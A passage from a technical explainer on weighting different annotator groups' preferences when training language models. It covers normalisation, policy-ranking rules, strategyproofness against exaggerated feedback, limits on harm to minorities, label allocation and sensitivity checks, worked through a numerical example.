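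Mongin shows that the problem remains when the planner learns people's utilities from their choices between gambles. The planner needs some comparison between people, and a common unit for measuring their gains is enough.

Complete ignorance about scale is an extreme assumption, and partial knowledge can be enough to make a choice. With two equally large types, y1 has the highest average until B's rewards are 1.5 times as large. A developer who is confident that the ratio is below 1.5 can choose y1 without knowing the exact ratio.

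### Ratings and normalisation

Asking annotators to score responses from 0 to 100, instead of comparing them, doesn't guarantee a common unit. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, point out that people use the same scale differently. One annotator may give scores between 0 and 10 and another between 90 and 100. Z-normalising each annotator's scores doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

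Craig Boutilier proved in 2003 that it is sufficient that everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and gives those outcomes the same two values. This is plausible for translation, where the developer can show every annotator a correct and an incorrect version. It's much less plausible for open-ended writing, and it fails in our example, where A's favourite response is B's least favourite.

The developer can rescale each type's rewards to run from 0 to 1. In the running example, A's rewards from y1, y2 and y3 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and B's become 0, 0.67 and 1. y2 then has the highest average. The rescaling divides A's rewards by 6 and B's by 3, so it's the same as giving B a weight of two thirds.

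The resulting weights depend on which responses the developer includes. Suppose we add one that's worth 5 to A and −20 to B. The model would never use it, but B's rewards now span 24 points, so B's weight falls to 0.2 and y1 wins again. A type can lose influence over ordinary responses because it strongly objects to a terrible one.

Normalisation also removes the minority's protection in the 90/10 case. There are only two responses, so each type gives one of them a 1 and the other a 0, and the average becomes a majority vote, which the offensive response wins by 0.9 to 0.1. A developer should therefore normalise only if they think the differences in range come mostly from measurement rather than from real differences in what people have at stake.

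### Ranking whole policies

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) reject the plain sum of rewards because doubling one person's reward function can change which policy it selects. They use only each person's ranking of policies, which stays the same when that person's rewards are shifted or rescaled. Since there are infinitely many policies, they define a policy's rank as the share of all policies that the person ranks below it. Geometrically, this share is a volume in the space of policies.

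With three responses, the space of policies is a triangle with a corner for each response. Alamdari and colleagues' version of the Borda count scores a policy by adding up the share of policies it beats for each user. Always giving y2 beats half of all policies for A and two thirds for B, for a total of 1.17. Always giving y1 beats every other policy for A and none for B, for a total of 1. Always giving y3 does the reverse and gets the same total. In this example, no mixture scores higher than always giving y2.

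They also adapt the proportional veto core, an older idea that lets any x% of people veto x% of the alternatives. In the 90/10 case, B can rule out the tenth of policies that use y2 most often, and A can rule out the nine tenths that use it least often. This leaves a policy that gives the offensive response about 90% of the time. The result is proportional in one sense, since each type gets its way about as often as its share of the population. But B still loses heavily most of the time so that A can gain half a point.

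Ranking policies also brings back a problem with pooled training, which is that irrelevant options can affect the result. Adding near-copies of a response changes the volumes and so can change the ranks. The algorithms need an explicit description of the states and actions that make up a policy, so a language model developer would probably have to apply them to a shortlist of responses. They seem most useful when the developer has no idea how the types' scales compare. When there's good evidence that one group has much more at stake, they discard that important information.

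### The incentive to exaggerate

If scale acts as a weight, annotators can gain influence by making their preferences look stronger. With pairwise comparisons, they can do this by removing the noise from their choices, without lying about which response they prefer.

| Comparison | B's normal rate | Rate that doubles B's rewards |
|---|---|---|
| y3 over y1 | 95.3% | 99.8% |
| y2 over y1 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
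| y3 over y2 | 73.1% | 88.1% |

If B's annotators choose at the higher rates, the response with the highest average reward changes from y1 to y2, which B prefers. A's annotators can do the same, and if both groups double their rewards, y1 has the highest average again, so the outcome depends on which group exaggerates more.

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study rules that remove this incentive. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of a response. They summarise a model by its impact, a vector of the average change in each feature when the model chooses between two options instead of picking at random. Each person's welfare is then a weighted sum of the entries in this vector, so maximising any weighted sum of people's welfare is a linear problem over a convex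 set of possible impacts. They cite Harsanyi's theorem to justify considering only such sums, and treat the weights as an explicit input.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such a rule is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of possible model behaviours, which their own report can't enlarge, and giving them their favourite. The weighted sum isn't strategyproof, because participants can add options to their menu by reporting stronger preferences.

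One strategyproof alternative is to hold a vote on each pair of responses, counting only which one each person prefers. Another is random dictatorship, which follows the preferences of one randomly chosen participant. Both ignore how strong people's preferences are. In the 90/10 case, a majority vote picks the offensive response, and random dictatorship picks it 90% of the time if every participant is equally likely to be chosen. In the running example, with two equally large types, random dictatorship picks y1 half the time and y3 the other half. The expected rewards are (7, 2.5), which is worse for B than y2 and no better for A.

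The developer therefore has to choose between using information about how strongly users feel and guarding against exaggeration. Exaggeration seems a minor concern with paid annotators, who usually gain nothing from changing the model. It matters much more if the feedback comes from organised users, or from companies and political groups that know how the developer will use it.

### Limits on harm

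A developer can maximise the average subject to a limit on how much any person or group loses, instead of setting weights directly. Wojtowicz and colleagues derive such rules, which include max-min as a special case. They measure welfare relative to a random choice, so a constant added to one person's rewards cancels out, as with the baselines discussed earlier.

In the running example, choosing at random among the three responses gives A an expected reward of 7 and B 2.67. Suppose the developer maximises the average without letting either type fall below these levels. With equally large types and no KL penalty, the best policy gives y2 83% of the time and y1 17%, which raises A's expected reward to 7.5 and leaves B's at 2.67. With a weight of 0.6 on B, y1 and y2 tie, so this policy is one of the optimal policies at that weight.

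A limit on harm therefore implies a weight, which the developer should calculate before agreeing to the limit. If B were 10% of users, the same limit would make each B user count 13.5 times as much as an A user. That may be acceptable when B risks serious harm.

### Whose feedback to collect

The more weight a type gets, the more the errors in its reward model matter. Suppose B supplies 10% of the labels and all labels are equally informative. The standard error of B's rewards is then three times that of A's. With weights equal to population shares, B's errors contribute a third as much to the combined reward as A's. With a weight of 0.75 on B, they contribute nine times as much. The combined error is smallest when each type's share of the labels equals its weight, so a developer who raises B's weight to 0.75 should also get 75% of the labels from B.

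In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, language models label most of the comparisons by predicting what each person would choose, and a limited budget pays for human labels on the rest. A person's utility here is how accurately the labels represent their preferences. The value of asking person i for one more label is approximately

(expected reduction in error) × w_i × U_i^(ρ − 1)

where w_i is a fixed weight, U_i is the person's current utility plus a small constant, and ρ is at most 1. The formula separates two reasons for listening to someone. The developer can raise w_i for people who are especially important to the application, such as students who want guided practice from a teaching assistant. Lowering ρ directs labels to anyone whose preferences the language models currently predict badly, and this priority fades as the labels improve.

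The paper proves that maximising average accuracy can leave a group far below its minimum standard, even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's standard. It also proves that if an allocation that meets all the standards exists, some set of group weights leads to one.

One experimental setting doubled the weight of a target group with 10% of the people and used ρ = −5 to favour people with inaccurate labels. With human labels on 20% of comparisons, the trained models closed 75–86% of the gap in average accuracy between training on AI labels alone and training on the true labels. However, the people were simulated, and the "human" labels came from an existing synthetic dataset. The comparisons also included a profile of each person, so the results don't show how much a universal policy would gain. Better labels for a group also don't by themselves give it a larger say, since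 a developer could represent B's preferences perfectly and still choose y1.

### Checks before fixing the weights

The average can rise while one group loses, so the first step is to calculate what each type gets. In the next table, B is 10% of users, β is 1, and the reference policy gives the three responses equal probability, so its expected reward is 7 for A and 2.67 for B.

| Weight on B | Relative weight per B user | Expected reward to A | Expected reward to B |
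|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.7 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 8.3 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 13.5 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.75 | 27 | 6.4 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 5.4 | 3.5 |

With equal weight per person, preference training leaves B worse off than no preference training. B needs a weight somewhere between 0.6 and 0.75 to return to its starting point. The developer may still decide that the gain to the other 90% justifies B's loss, but an overall average wouldn't have shown that loss.

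The same table shows how sensitive the results are to the weights. If the results barely change across all the weights people might reasonably defend, there's little point in arguing over them. If they change a lot, the developer should publish the weights and the reasons for them. The weights may have come from the pool of annotators, so it's also worth recalculating them from the population of users.

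The developer can test sensitivity to scale by multiplying one type's rewards by, say, one half and two, and training again. The developer should then rescale the weights to add up to one, or the test will also change the effective strength of the KL penalty. In the running example, doubling B's rewards changes the winner if the types are equally large. If B is only 10% of users, B's rewards would have to be more than 13.5 times as large to change the winner, so the average's choice of y1 is much less sensitive to scale, however bad y1 is for B.

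The developer can also look for evidence that some annotators are noisier than others by including pairs where everyone should care equally about getting the better response, such as a correct answer and a corrupted copy of it. If A's annotators choose the correct answer 95% of the time and B's choose it 82% of the time, the fitted reward differences are about 3 points for A and 1.5 for B. If the developer assumes the true stakes are equal, it would double B's rewards, and with two equally large types this is enough to replace y1 with y2.
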